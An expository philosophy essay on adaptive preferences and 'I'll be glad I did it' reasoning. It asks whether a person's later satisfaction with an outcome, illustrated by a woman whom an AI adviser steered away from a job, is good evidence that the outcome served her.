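# Adaptive preferences and later approval: does being satisfied with an outcome show that it served you?

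## What adaptive preferences are and why they cast doubt on later approval

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds because of what was available or what happened to them, rather than because of the merits of the options. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have used the idea to argue that people's satisfaction with their lives can be a poor guide to how well those lives are going. The idea also bears on later approval, which is a person's judgment, after living with an outcome, that it was good or right for them. If people tend to approve of whatever happened to them, later approval is weaker evidence than it seems that an outcome served them.

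Suppose Ana is offered a job in another city and asks an AI adviser whether to take it. The adviser steers her towards staying, and she turns the job down. When asked a year later, she says she is glad she stayed.

Perhaps staying was good for Ana and she can now see that it was. Or perhaps she would have been glad either way. If she had moved, she might have found a flat, made some friends and said a year later that she was glad she went. Both explanations predict what she said, so we can't tell from her words alone whether staying was good for her. Both may even be true, since staying may have been the better choice even if she would have approved of the worse one too. It would help to know what she would have said if she had taken the job, but we can't find out.

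Developers of AI systems still have good reason to ask Ana. They train these systems partly on people's judgments of the systems' answers, and a judgment given on the spot can reflect little more than how sensible the advice sounded. A year later, Ana knows whether her old job lasted, what her evenings are like and how often she sees her family, none of which she or the adviser knew when they talked. But Ana may also have changed during that year.

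### The fox's preference

The best-known account of such a change is *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster. It starts from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, nobody loses anything if the fox goes without the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never eat them, and Elster found it hard to see how such a preference could justify withholding them. Elster called this process adaptive preference formation.

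Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, restates the definition to say that a preference is adaptive when the person holds it because they believe some options are unavailable, and not because of the qualities of the options that remain. The process is also unconscious. Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which someone notices the limits on what they can obtain and deliberately trains themselves to want something within those limits. He adds that the fox's kind of adjustment usually lowers the person's opinion of the options they can't have, and tends to shift the preference further than the constraint required.

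Richard Holton describes the consequence that matters most for Ana in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*. If someone's preferences adapt without limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them gives no guidance about what to do. If Ana would have been glad in either city, the aim of satisfying her preferences gives no guidance about which city to choose.

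Unlike the fox's grapes, the job was within her reach until she declined it and the employer hired somebody else. She may have started to think less of it only then. The wider definition covers this, because it includes what happened to a person as well as what was available. Her case would be different if the adviser had set out to make her want to stay. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*, that Elster puts desires that someone else deliberately induces in a separate class.

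### Feelings, rankings and standards

At least three processes could lead Ana to say she is glad, and they change different things in her.

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling, good or bad, as its cause persists. A pay rise that delighted someone in January is by the summer simply what they earn. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, set out a common model of how this works. How a person feels today depends on the gap between today's circumstances and the level they have grown used to, and a gap of zero feels neutral. The accustomed level keeps moving towards recent experience:

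accustomed level today = *a* × yesterday's circumstances + (1 − *a*) × yesterday's accustomed level

Here *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose *a* is one half and a salesman has always sold three encyclopedias a day. On Tuesday he sells five and feels two units better than neutral. He sells twelve on Wednesday and four on Thursday. On Friday he sells five again but feels one unit worse than neutral, because he is now used to six.

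In this model every steady condition eventually feels neutral, so after long enough Ana's mood would be the same in a good job as in a dull one. Frederick and Loewenstein think that goes too far, since an average pizza is still a pleasure, and they suggest adding a constant for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is in itself. Without that constant, Ana's settled mood could not show which city suited her. The model also predicts that enthusiasm fades as much as regret does. If staying was wonderful for Ana, hedonic adaptation would leave her less pleased than she ought to be, so it better explains why a disappointment stops hurting than why anyone is glad.

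The fading can happen in two ways, which Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. If his neutral point then shifts, the small cell comes to feel normal and he begins to care a good deal about getting the larger one. If he becomes desensitised, everything moves him less, including the larger cell. When asking his opinion of the cells, it helps to know which change has happened, because he is a sensitive judge of the difference between them only if his neutral point has shifted.

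Sour grapes is the process by which someone, like the fox in the fable, comes to think less of an option because it is out of reach. For example, a university rejects an applicant, and within a month she describes it as a snobbish place that she would have hated. She may not feel any better, but she now ranks the university lower. Holton points out that the fable blurs two cases. A fox who calls ripe grapes sour is mistaken about the grapes, while a fox who has merely stopped wanting them has made no mistake, so checking the facts will only expose the first. If Ana says that rents in the other city are ruinous, somebody can look them up, but there is no similar check if she says that she no longer cares for that sort of career.

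There is also resignation, which means lowering one's hopes or standards to what seems possible, without necessarily feeling better. A tenant asks her landlord three winters running to mend the heating, then gives up. When a survey arrives, she ticks "satisfactory". She is as cold as before and would still prefer a warm flat, but she has changed what she counts as satisfactory. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) argues that people who do not desire what lies beyond their means may value it as much as anyone does and show only "an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment".

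So Ana might say "I'm glad I stayed" because she no longer feels the pang of turning down the job, because she thinks less of the job since losing it, or because she now expects less from working life than she did. Often these reasons will be mixed. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) criticize psychologists for treating adaptation too much like the eye's adjustment to light. They distinguish no longer feeling something from still feeling it but judging it differently, and they take seriously the possibility that people in some studies have only relabelled an unchanged experience. They also point out that judgments affect feelings. If Ana keeps telling herself that the other city would have been awful, she may well come to feel better at home.

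### The contented poor

The argument is most persuasive for lives much harder than Ana's. Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. He denies that such a person is doing well just because he is happy. He thinks desires are no better a measure, because people at the bottom of a society adjust what they want to what they can get. Sen still counts happiness as one valuable thing among several, and he accepts that desires are some evidence of what people value. But he objects that the distortion runs in one direction. People who have the least learn to want the least, so comparing how satisfied people are makes the worst conditions look better than they are.

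Nussbaum uses adaptive preferences to argue against letting existing preferences settle basic political principles or measure the quality of life. One of her examples is Jayamma, who worked at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought that was how things were and would remain. If her preferences decide the matter, her acquiescence counts as a reason not to change the wages.

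Nussbaum also reports a survey, used by Sen, that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, a group that tends to be particularly badly off in health and nutrition. The widows were probably less healthy than the widowers, so such a large gap in the opposite direction is hard to attribute to chance. Its cause is less clear. The widows may have lost the sense that anything was wrong, lowered their idea of good health, or felt that a widow ought not to complain. Klausen and colleagues list norms of modesty and gratitude among the explanations researchers have offered for apparent adaptation.

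Observers can also mistake trade-offs for adapted preferences, a warning that the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns passes on in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A woman who takes the best of a poor set of options and says it was the best available has judged her situation correctly.

How much this counts against Ana's answer depends on what counts as a benefit. If well-being is just happiness, Ana's contentment is good wherever it came from, and the only remaining doubt is whether she would have been happier in the other city. Sen and Nussbaum hold that well-being also depends on what a person is able to do and be. On their view, even if Ana is as happy as she says, and happier than she would have been in the other city, staying may not have served her.

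### Adapting and learning

Many people change their minds after a choice because they have learned something. Suppose that Ana barely knew her manager when the offer came, and that over the year he has turned out to be the best teacher she has ever had. By staying, she has learned about a merit her job already had, so her approval is the better-informed judgment that developers were hoping to collect. In adaptation, by contrast, she knows no more about the merits of the two jobs than she did before, and her preference has shifted to fit the one she has.

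As Nussbaum reports, Elster tells these apart by whether they reverse: learning tends to be irreversible, while adaptation reverses with circumstances. Someone who prefers the city when in the city and the country when in the country has adapted both times. If Ana moved after all and was soon just as glad to be in the new place, that would suggest that her earlier gladness was not based on much she had learned about the old one. The test is rough, because a year of settling in can make a preference permanent even if the person learns nothing from it.

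Repeated exposure makes the distinction even harder to draw. Frederick and Loewenstein describe the "mere exposure effect", in which people come to like things they were at first indifferent to, such as photographs of faces or Pakistani folk music, just by encountering them repeatedly. The listeners' growing pleasure in the music doesn't show whether they have begun to hear what is good in it or like it only because it has become familiar.

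Learning can also make people less satisfied. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to women who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, they had apparently felt no anger about this, and they did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had risen sharply, so an official who tracked only complaints would have judged the programme a failure.

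Critics call such programmes brainwashing, in effect arguing that the organisers have replaced one piece of conditioning with another. Part of Nussbaum's answer is that clean water and enough food matter whatever anyone has learned to feel about them. But she also gives weight to the women's later approval, namely that they were pleased with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. So she cannot be objecting to later approval as such. Unlike Ana, who has tried only one of her two cities, these women had lived under both conditions by the time Nussbaum met them.

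## Philosophical accounts of which adapted preferences to trust

Many children wish they could fly, and later stop wishing it. The philosopher Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out that even Nussbaum counts this as an adaptive preference, and one that we are better off for having. Since some adjustments to what is possible are plainly sensible, philosophers have looked for tests of which adapted preferences deserve trust. Some examine how the preference arose, some look at what the person has settled for, and others leave the verdict to the person's own reflection. Anyone who knew enough about Ana could apply these tests to her statement that she is glad she stayed.

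### How the preference arose

Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he badly wanted. In a 1982 essay, also called *Sour grapes*, Elster describes several ways the man might cope. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about what happened. He may decide that the top job wasn't worth having anyway, which is adaptation. Or he may rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a lower post allows, which Elster calls character planning.

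A man who adapted to his situation and a man who deliberately planned to change his preferences might both say a year later that they are happy where they are. According to Elster, an unconscious drive moved the man who adapted, while the planner acted on a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. Elster thinks only the planner's new preference is compatible with autonomy, which is roughly being the author of one's own wants.

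Unlike the fox, planners usually try to think better of what they have, so whether Ana praises her evenings at home or runs down the other city may indicate how she adapted. But Elster concludes that in general we can tell the two kinds of adaptation apart only by looking at how the want formed. That would take a record of Ana's thinking as it changed, which she can't supply from memory if she adapted unconsciously.

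Colburn tries to explain why it should matter that the process is hidden. He calls an influence on a preference covert if the person is necessarily unaware of it, which excludes influences she merely hasn't noticed. A preference formed this way is not one she has decided on for herself. Character planning avoids this objection even when it uses hidden means, because the person makes the important decision openly. For example, someone who has failed to change her own tastes might hire an expert in covert persuasion to do it.

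One check based on this account is to tell Ana that she may like her old job more because the new one is no longer available. If she stops being glad, her gladness depended on not knowing this. If she is still glad, we can conclude less, since she may not believe the explanation.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influences. The people who came to enjoy Pakistani folk music through repeated exposure presumably didn't notice the effect of the repetition, and it is hard to see why they should give up the music on learning of it. Still, their enjoyment is weak evidence that somebody chose the right music for them, because they might have come to enjoy other music just as much.

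### Giving the option back

Elster's other test is whether a preference reverses when circumstances change, which can be checked without knowing what goes on in a person's mind. He introduces it with a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but would rather stay in the countryside. Sen had observed that reluctance to move may not last, and that this affects how much weight a government should give it. As Elster reads him, Sen's point would justify moving the labourer to the city if he would prefer city life after the move.

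Elster replies that it matters why the labourer would come to prefer the city. If he had only got used to it, he would get used to the farm again once he was sent back, so his later approval would justify moving him either way.

When preferences change through learning, Elster gives more weight to the person who has tried both ways of life, and he imagines a policy of letting people sample alternatives before they commit to one. Children who spent every second year in the countryside would choose better between town and country, but he thinks they would have less character.

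Ana's would-be employer could apply the test by repeating the offer. Breakey describes people who work up scorn for something they can't have and dwell on its defects while still wanting it. They drop the scorn quite easily when the thing becomes available. If Ana has spent a year calling the other city unbearable but accepts the new offer at once, we can discount what she said. If she turns the job down again, that is better evidence of what she wants than anything she said while the job was unavailable.

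Ana's refusal of a repeated offer would still not settle whether to trust her preference. Elster admits that addiction can also be irreversible, and that people can lose a preference they acquired by learning. A repeated offer is also only a partial reversal, because Ana would be refusing it from the home she has got used to. For a full reversal, she would have to live in the other city for a while, much as former patients have lived with and without a condition.

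When nobody can reverse the outcome, Elster suggests looking at the options the person could in fact obtain. If someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it and knows that she is free not to, then necessity cannot have produced the want, though some other dubious process may have. Ana's original decision passes this test because she could have gone, but her gladness a year later fails it because by then she had no choice. Elster also finds some reassurance in unmet wants, since someone who openly longs for many things she can't have is less likely to have adapted her wants to her circumstances. If Ana says she is glad about the job but miserable about her flat, what she says about the job is slightly more credible.

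He also proposes, tentatively, a condition that compares a person's rankings under two different option sets. Write *x* P₁ *y* if the person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she faces the first set, and *x* P₂ *y* if she does so when she faces the second. Her preferences meet the condition if there is no pair of options for which

*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

When the options change, a preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference should not reverse. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch when he gives up on grapes. Elster also describes a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, would rather be a guard than be free.

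An interviewer could check this condition with two questionnaires, provided Ana answered the first before she decided. But a reversal would not show that she had adapted. If she preferred the new job last year and prefers the old one now, she may have learned how good her manager is, and Elster thinks preferences based on such learning should count. The condition can identify approvals that need explaining, but explaining them requires a further test, such as the renewed offer.

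Some people instead tend to prefer what they don't have. Elster mentions someone who prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London. If a person like that says she is glad to be where she is, we should take her more seriously than most.

### Judging what the person has settled for

Nussbaum's test does not depend on how Ana came to have her preferences. It uses Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, things every person should be able to do and be, which include living a life of normal length, having good health, being safe from violence and having some control over one's surroundings. If a woman approves of conditions that deny her one of these, Nussbaum does not take her approval to settle whether the conditions are acceptable. Similarly, an inspector can find out whether a village has clean water without knowing how the villagers came to accept dirty water.

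Serene Khader defends a related view in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in conditions hostile to it, and that they would probably change if they could examine them and live in better conditions. Khader does not assume that people with such preferences lack autonomy. For example, a wife who eats last and gets the least food may have thought hard about what her husband's family will tolerate.

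Critics call such accounts paternalist because they let an outsider tell a contented woman that she is wrong about her own life. Nussbaum concedes that her list conflicts with many women's preferences about themselves and many men's preferences about women. Her main reply is that governments should aim to give people capabilities without making anyone use them. A government following this advice would, for example, open a school for women and let each woman decide whether to attend. This answers much of the charge, but she acknowledges that some of it remains, because the kind of choice on her list involves critical reasoning that plays little part in many people's lives.

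In reply, Khader treats an aid worker's suspicion of a problem as a reason to talk to the woman and work out a response with her. The conversation may reveal that the aid worker had misunderstood. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks at the options a person had instead of what she prefers. If a woman chose a traditional role when she had decent alternatives, nobody needs to second-guess her choice. If she had no decent alternatives, the problem is her options, and we can say so without criticising her.

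These accounts are most useful where the deprivation is severe. They would justify asking more questions of a malnourished woman who says she is well. But Ana had two decent options, and either city would leave her fed, safe and free, so neither Nussbaum's list nor Terlazzo's standard gives any reason to doubt her approval. That approval could still come entirely from getting used to her situation.

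### Preferences that survive reflection

Bruckner thinks philosophers have been too quick to distrust adaptation. According to Breakey, he argued in 2009 that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, even if she never does examine it. How she acquired the preference does not matter much, because she can keep it autonomously even if she did not acquire it that way.

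Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, however badly her parents behaved. But her love of tennis doesn't show that they were right to force her, or that she would not have loved the violin.

Breakey goes further and recommends one kind of adaptation, which he calls "Hellenistic" after the Stoics and Epicureans. In Hellenistic adaptation, a person stops wanting something because, given her situation, wanting it was not making her happy. She avoids disappointment and the anxiety of depending on things she can't control. The Stoic Epictetus held that whoever can grant or withhold what you want is your master, so on his view wanting less also makes you freer.

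Unlike the fox, she does not conclude that nobody would enjoy what she has given up. Breakey also doubts that Elster can draw a sharp line between planning one's character and adapting. A man who burns his photographs of a former lover and tells himself to get over her is shaping his desires, though with much less discipline than a Stoic. If ordinary efforts like his count as autonomous, so does much everyday adaptation.

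Bruckner's test and Breakey's defence both depend on what the person knows. Breakey takes a case from Epictetus, who described girls of fourteen devoting themselves to their appearance because men's flattery had taught them that nothing else about them mattered. They had adjusted to what they thought was their only prospect of happiness, and might well not endorse the adjustment if they knew of other prospects. Bruckner accepts that it is hard to say how much reflection to require. If the test requires too little, people could endorse plainly irrational preferences. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too much, and Ana would fail immediately because she has never lived in the other city.

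The test is also difficult to use on later approval because Ana would reflect with the standards she has now. If a year in a dull job has lowered her expectations of work, she may examine her contentment carefully and endorse it because it meets those lower expectations. Bruckner aims to show that an adaptive preference can give a person good reasons to act. Ana's may well do so, since she has no reason to uproot herself from a life she likes, but it doesn't follow that the adviser was right a year ago.

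Breakey limits what others may infer from a sensible adaptation. A woman in an illiberal society may reasonably stop wanting a career, and other people should respect that when they decide how to treat her. But if she concludes that a career would be wrong for any woman, including her daughters, she makes the fox's mistake. Her preference was wise in her circumstances, but it is little guide to how to share out opportunities among people in different ones. For the same reason, Ana's contentment gives the adviser little reason to steer its next client towards staying at home.

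### Testimony from disabled people

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and other people often attribute this to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues against dismissing them this way. People also adapt to facts about themselves such as their height and sex, and we don't usually conclude that they are wrong to be content. To treat contentment with a disability differently, we must already believe that the disability is bad for the person, which is the question their testimony was supposed to help answer.

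In *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) quotes a historical comparison by Barnes. Most people now take it as common sense that it is worse to be disabled. In the 1950s most people thought the same about being gay, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought it about being female. A listener in either period could have dismissed a gay man's or a woman's contentment as making the best of a misfortune.

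Barnes's argument works well against anyone who infers from adaptation alone that a report is mistaken. It is less effective where there are independent grounds for concern, such as when a malnourished woman says she is in good health. In that case, though, the doubt comes from her weight and blood tests, and adaptation only helps to explain why she made the report. Non-disabled people have also adapted, by building their lives around the abilities they have, so their horror at the thought of losing one may be no better informed than a disabled person's contentment.

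The political philosopher Jessica Begon suggests that the disagreement rests partly on an ambiguity. When we call a preference adaptive, we may mean that it is a poor guide to what is good for the person or to what society owes them. The second claim requires no judgment about whether the person is rational. For example, a city may owe a wheelchair user a ramp to a library that has only steps, even if he is content to stay away and is right that his life is going well.

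### Whether adaptation is the fault at all

H. E. Baber argued in 2007 that philosophers have misdescribed the standard cases, because the women in Nussbaum's examples prefer their condition only to the worse alternatives available to them. If the kiln owner offered Jayamma equal pay, she would presumably take it. If so, even someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants can explain why she is badly off without a theory of distorted preferences.

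Breakey reads another of Nussbaum's cases in much the same way. Vasanti was in an abusive marriage, and she seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. Breakey points out that she hated it throughout. She had stopped believing that her suffering gave anyone a reason to act, so hers is a case of resignation. To help her, a reformer would need to change that belief and her prospects, but not her preferences.

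If Baber and Breakey are right, part of the problem is how people ask the question. When asked whether she is satisfied, Vasanti may report what she has learned to put up with. If someone asked whether she would leave if she had a safe place to go and an income, she might give a very different answer. But rewording the question would not help with someone whose wants really have changed, because that person would turn down the alternative even if it were offered.

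Dale Dorsey makes a more general objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). Philosophers often cite adaptive preferences as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice or the personal good, and Dorsey thinks their relentless focus on them is a mistake. We can see the appeal of his view by comparing two equally contented women who do the same heavy work for the same low pay. One of them once wanted more and adapted, while the other never wanted more. If something is wrong with how the first woman's life is going, the same seems to be wrong with the second's, so adaptation can't explain it. Adaptation can also occur without anything being wrong, as when an adult no longer hopes to fly.

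*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by arguing that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, in which the person changes the meaning of the reasons behind the preference. Suppose Ana was drawn to the new job because it was "challenging", meaning that it would teach her something. A year later she says she is glad she stayed because her old job is challenging, but she now means that it tires her out. She believes she has been faithful to her reasons, but she has kept only the word. A listener would need a record of what she meant at the start to catch this.

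Even if Dorsey is right that adaptation has no special importance for ethics, Ana's approval is no better as evidence that the outcome served her, because adaptation may still be a process that would have made her glad in either city.

### Poor evidence and lesser value

Philosophers make two objections to adapted satisfaction. One is that it is poor evidence that the outcome served the person, because they would have approved of a worse outcome too. The other is that it is worth less to the person than satisfaction that arose in some better way. Someone can consistently accept either objection and reject the other.

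Elster's discussion of the Industrial Revolution in *Sour grapes* concerns only worth. He supposes that industry made people richer but also made them want more, so that they ended up more frustrated. The following figures, invented to fit his assumptions, give a population's total satisfaction with each way of life, judged first by the wants people had before industrialization and then by the wants they had afterwards.

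| | Life before industry | Early industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the earlier wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| By the later wants | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Someone who knows only how people rank the three lives can make no recommendation, because people rank the old life above early industrial life before industrialization and below it afterwards. Someone who can add up satisfaction will compare the 10 that people once had with the 6 they have now, and conclude that they were better off before. Elster rejects that conclusion because he thinks the autonomy people gain when they stop fitting their wants to their prospects may outweigh the satisfaction they lose. His example specifies how satisfied people are, so his objection can't be to the evidence of their satisfaction. He would value resignation and the fulfilment of an autonomous want differently even if an instrument measured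 the same pleasure in both.

Hedonists take the opposite view, because they hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. On this view, Ana's contentment, if it is real, benefits her in full however it arose, though her approval may still be poor evidence that staying served her better than going. Hedonists should also be wary of statements like "I'm glad", since people may say this without feeling any better.

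Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, so whether staying benefited Ana depends on which wants count. If her current wants count, staying has benefited her, but going might have benefited her just as much by giving her different wants to satisfy. Some desire theorists count only the wants a person would have if she were well informed. They could accept the part of Ana's gladness that comes from discovering how good her manager is, but would discount any part that would vanish if she knew what the other job was like.

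Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. If contentment is also on the list, Ana's counts for something even if she has merely adapted. But it can't be the whole of her benefit, and she might be content while the other things on the list go badly. An objective-list theorist would learn more about whether staying served her by asking how often she sees her friends and what she has learned at work than by asking whether she is glad she stayed.

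## Arguments from "you'll be glad I did it"

A woman who had a son at fourteen may say at thirty that she is glad she did, even though it meant giving up an education. She understands what she missed, and no amount of reflection would change her mind, because she loves her son and he would not exist if she had waited. Yet few people would take her gladness as a reason for other fourteen-year-olds to have children. So approving of a choice later can be entirely reasonable and still be poor evidence that the choice was good.

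The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses a case like this to find the fault in an everyday way of deciding. People often settle a choice by imagining how they will look back on it. Harman stays in to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knows that tomorrow she will be glad she did, and that looks like good reasoning. With the assumption it seems to need, it runs as follows:

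1. If I do this, I will later be glad I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and not the result of misleading evidence.
2. If I can expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse placed to judge, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to do this.
4. So I should do it.

"Glad" here means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever one's mood. The qualification in the first premise excludes cases such as a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and makes them pleased with those choices. Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires, after a similar principle about beliefs. Under that principle, if I know that tomorrow I will reasonably think a bridge unsafe, with evidence at least as good as today's, I should think so now.

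### Glad of a worse outcome

A fourteen-year-old could go through the same four steps. She can predict that she would love her child and would never wish him away, so it seems she should conceive now. Harman also imagines the parents of a deaf baby, who could have her deafness cured. If they leave her deaf, by the time she is twenty, deafness will have shaped her character and friendships. They will love her as she is and won't wish she had become someone very different. Harman thinks that the teenager should wait and that the parents should choose the cure. Harman's view of deafness is controversial, but the teenager's case is enough to show that the reasoning can go wrong.

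Someone might answer that love has made these later preferences unreasonable. Harman disagrees, because the parents can accept that their daughter's life would have gone better with hearing and still reasonably not want a different daughter. She rejects the second premise instead. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about the bridge is the same today and tomorrow. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. The girl does not yet have a child to love, so she can't use love for him as a reason to conceive him.

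The mother's preference is adaptive in the wide sense, but unlike the fox, she does not need to think less of the life she missed. She has not learned anything surprising either, because she could have predicted at fourteen that she would love her child.

Harman still counts gladness as evidence in ordinary cases. When she is choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film, the paper matters more, which is why she should work on it and why she will be glad she did. Gladness stops being good evidence when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. For example, the army may make a recruit tougher and more respectful of authority, and also make him value those traits, so that he can no longer identify with the person he would have been had he not joined.

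Suppose Ana met Tomas at a neighbour's party two months after she turned down the job, and they now live together. She is glad she stayed, because otherwise she would never have met him. Tomas is a benefit of staying, but her gladness doesn't show how staying compares with going, since she might have met someone in the other city and been just as glad to have met him. In *La Révolution est un bloc?*, James Lenman (2016) imagines a people who marry strangers and nearly always come to love them. Before the wedding, a man has no reason to choose Bertha on the grounds that he would come to love her, because he would come to love anyone else he married. Once he loves her, he has a very strong reason to be glad that he married her.

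Ana also knows Tomas in detail, while the man she might have met is only a possibility. Setiya (2016), in *Retrospection*, argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the mere fact that such reasons exist. Camil Golub, in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, doubts that this explains everything. He thinks his life would have been better if his parents had moved from Romania to France when he was a child, yet he is glad they stayed. He believes it would still be reasonable to be glad if he learned everything about the French life, because that life would not have included his spouse, his friends and probably philosophy, and because his actual history has become part of who he is.

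Golub observes that this kind of gladness tends to grow with time. In one of his examples, every economics PhD programme Sonya applies to rejects her, and some months later, in a dull office job, she regrets the rejections. If she goes on to build relationships and projects she would not otherwise have had, she may one day be glad of the rejections, even if she would have had a better life as an economist. This weakens the case for asking Ana after a year instead of on the day, because by then she may have formed attachments that would make her glad of a worse choice.

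Asking Ana how glad she is won't solve the problem, because people can be gladder of the worse choice. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If she decides against it, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent, but if she has the child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable.

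### Deciding for somebody else

Parents often tell a child, "You'll be glad I made you do this." In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard asks whether such a prediction can show that treating someone a certain way is permissible, even if it isn't the best option. Gerald Dworkin defended a version of the idea in 1983, describing parental control as a wager that the children will come to see its wisdom. One attraction of the idea is that it requires parents to consider what the child will actually value. A boy who hates his piano lessons may grow up to love music and thank his parents for them.

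But Howard also repeats a story from the writer A. J. Liebling about an old clown of the Fratellini family. The clown said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could perhaps have predicted that his son would be grateful, yet breaking the boy's legs was obviously wrong.

John Rawls had raised a similar problem by imagining a psychiatrist whose treatment, such as shock therapy, would replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. The psychiatrist says that the treatment is permissible because she will be glad of it. Asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have given her the treatment. Howard agrees that this justifies nothing, but thinks Rawls was too quick to dismiss later approval altogether. Piano lessons also help to create the tastes that lead a child to approve of them as an adult,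 and the adult may have good reasons for those tastes.

Howard's solution is to consider the person's attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. On her view, one person's later attitude can justify another's action if we can reasonably predict that

- she would reasonably be glad if the other person did it, and
- she would reasonably regret it if the other person did not.

The psychiatrist can't meet the second condition. If he leaves the patient alone, she will keep her old beliefs and be glad that nobody shocked her out of them. Her approval after the treatment therefore does nothing to justify it, however sincere she is.

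Suppose Ana's adviser steered her towards staying, and defends this by saying that she was glad a year later. If she would have been equally glad after moving, the adviser could have used the same defence for the opposite advice, so the advice needs another justification, such as what the two jobs offered. Her gladness does support the advice if she would have spent the year in the other city wishing she had stayed.

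Even if someone would be glad either way, it doesn't follow that either choice is fine. Harman's fourteen-year-old would be glad if she conceived now and also if she waited, because she would love whichever child she had, but that doesn't make it reasonable to conceive now. Howard reaches a similar conclusion about the deaf baby without assuming that it is worse to be deaf. She thinks the child could reasonably be glad whether or not his parents chose a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people access to sound, so they have to decide on other grounds.

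The clown's son would also have been glad to keep his legs unbroken. Howard breaks this tie by pointing out that the injury limits what the boy can do with his life, so the father can't tell whether his son's later gladness is just making the best of a bad situation. The boy's gladness at having sound legs would raise no such doubt. This seems right, but the argument now rests mostly on the boy's lost options, which we could have counted against the father without asking how his son would feel.

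Howard is also more suspicious of ordinary gladness than Harman, who accepts it as evidence unless something defeats it. Suppose the alternative to working on the paper is seeing an old friend. Harman might be glad of either evening, though neither would change whom she loves or who she is. Howard seems right. Working on the paper looks like the better choice in the original example because we assume Harman would have regretted going to the film.

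Harman had considered a rule much like Howard's and left open whether it holds. If attachment can make people reasonably glad of a worse choice, perhaps aversion could make them reasonably regret a better one. Even a contrast between gladness and regret could then mislead, though she did not find a clear example. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because only one of the futures happens. Howard suggests learning about the others from people who have lived through them, and researchers have sometimes compared groups who received opposite outcomes.

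### Approving of what a life depended on

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, argues that gladness about the people we love extends to the events that brought them into our lives. To affirm something, in his sense, is to prefer on balance that it happened, and to be committed to that preference much as one is committed to an intention. A mother who affirms her child's existence must also affirm her decision to conceive him, because he would not exist without it. She therefore can't wish on balance that she had decided otherwise. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. He still thinks the decision was wrong, and that being unable to regret it does not justify it after the fact.

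Bernard Williams had come to a different conclusion about an imaginary painter, based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams thought that if the painter succeeds, he can't fundamentally regret leaving, and that this justifies his leaving retroactively. In *Replies*, Wallace accepts that the painter can't wish on balance that he had stayed, but denies that this justifies what he did. Karen Jones, in *Regret and Affirmation*, explains that retroactive justification is unattractive because we want to be able to say that the young mother did something she had most reason not to do, and that the objections to it did not go away when she came to love her child.

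Wallace applies the affirmation dynamic to the distant past. If someone's grandparents met in a refugee camp, loving her may commit us to affirming the war that sent them there. Nobody would treat that love as evidence that the war was good. If Wallace is right, a person who says "I wouldn't change a thing" may sincerely be affirming her whole past because of a few people in it, so we learn very little from this about whether any particular event served her.

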